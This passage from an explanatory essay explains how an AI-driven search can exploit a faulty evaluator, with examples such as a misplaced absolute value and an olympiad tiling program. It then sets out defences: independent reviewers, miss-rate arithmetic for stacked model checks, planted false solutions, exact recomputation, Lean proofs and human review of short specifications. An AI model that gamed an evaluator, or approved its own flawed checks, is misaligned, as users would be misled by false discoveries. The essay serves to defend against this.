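A search can exploit a faulty evaluator even if a different model wrote the candidates, because selection favors whatever scores well. The main danger is a reviewer that shares the misunderstanding behind the fault, since it will approve the evaluator and then the false discovery. A reviewer without that misunderstanding has a chance of noticing the fault.

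Checking an evaluator also requires another standard of correctness, and if an AI wrote that standard, it needs checking too. The studies above all ended this chain of checks with something the AI system hadn't written. Nagda and colleagues used a brute-force calculation, *Verus-SpecGym* used hacks found by contestants, Du and colleagues used laboratory experiments, and Zhang and colleagues chose reach as the measure themselves. Human-written evaluators have the same problem, as the benchmark audits show. The practical issue is which standard is reliable and feasible to use.

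If one model misses 25.7% of faulty evaluators and a second model independently misses the same share, only 6.6% get past both. If the second model misses half of the faulty evaluators that got past the first, about 13% get past both. Models that learned from similar text probably share some errors, so the real figure may be closer to 13%. Combining two different kinds of check may help more than using two models. In the work on gadgets, running the code on test networks caught some errors that the judge missed, and vice versa.

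Before a run, the user can test the evaluator on many planted false solutions, which are candidates known to be wrong. If it rejects all n of them, the user can be about 95% confident that its false-acceptance rate on candidates of that kind is below 3/n. Rejecting all of 300 false solutions supports a rate below 1%. A long search may need a rate below one in 10,000, and to support that the evaluator would have to reject about 30,000 without accepting any.

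A program can generate thirty thousand overlapping circle packings in seconds, but packings with an obvious overlap don't test what happens when a coordinate is not a number. If the evaluator's author also writes the false solutions used to test it, the evaluator and the tests may omit the same fault. Exploits from earlier search runs, or attacks by people with a reason to break the evaluator, are better tests because they don't come from its author.

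Recomputing the winner's score exactly with a slow, simple program removes errors from speed optimizations, rounding or approximation, and doesn't require trusting the model that wrote the fast version. But it only confirms the score as defined. A brute-force check of the olympiad tiling program on perfect squares would have confirmed every result but missed the program's inconsistent performance on other sizes.

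**Proof.** Someone could also prove that a fast evaluator always gives the same answer as a slow one. That would keep the search from wrongly rejecting good candidates, which rechecking the winner can't do. *VERINA* (2025) tested models on 189 Lean tasks that ask for code, a formal specification and a proof. The models struggled with all three, especially the proofs. Models have since proved open conjectures in Lean, so this result is probably out of date. But even with a stronger prover, a proof only shows that the code meets its formal specification, which may not capture what the user wanted.

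**Human review of a short specification.** People can read a ten-line definition of what counts as a solution, even though they may be unable to audit a thousand lines of optimized code. Thomas Bloom did this kind of review on 18 AI-written Lean statements for the Erdős benchmark. The reviewer must understand the purpose of the problem, but has to review each definition only once, however often the AI system rewrites the fast evaluator.

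Short definitions can still be wrong, like the AlphaEvolve evaluator with the misplaced absolute value, or Erdős's problem 124 with its apparently missing condition. Reading a definition may not be enough, so a reviewer could also work out a few cases by hand, especially those where a missing condition would change the answer. Checking a single function with a deep negative trough would have exposed the misplaced absolute value.

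These checks work best together when a problem has a short definition that a computer can evaluate exactly. A person reviews the definition, an AI system writes a fast evaluator for the search, and a slower program that applies the definition directly checks whether the best result is valid. A new antibiotic can also be defined briefly, as a drug that kills bacteria without harming the patient, but no program can compute whether a molecule meets that definition.
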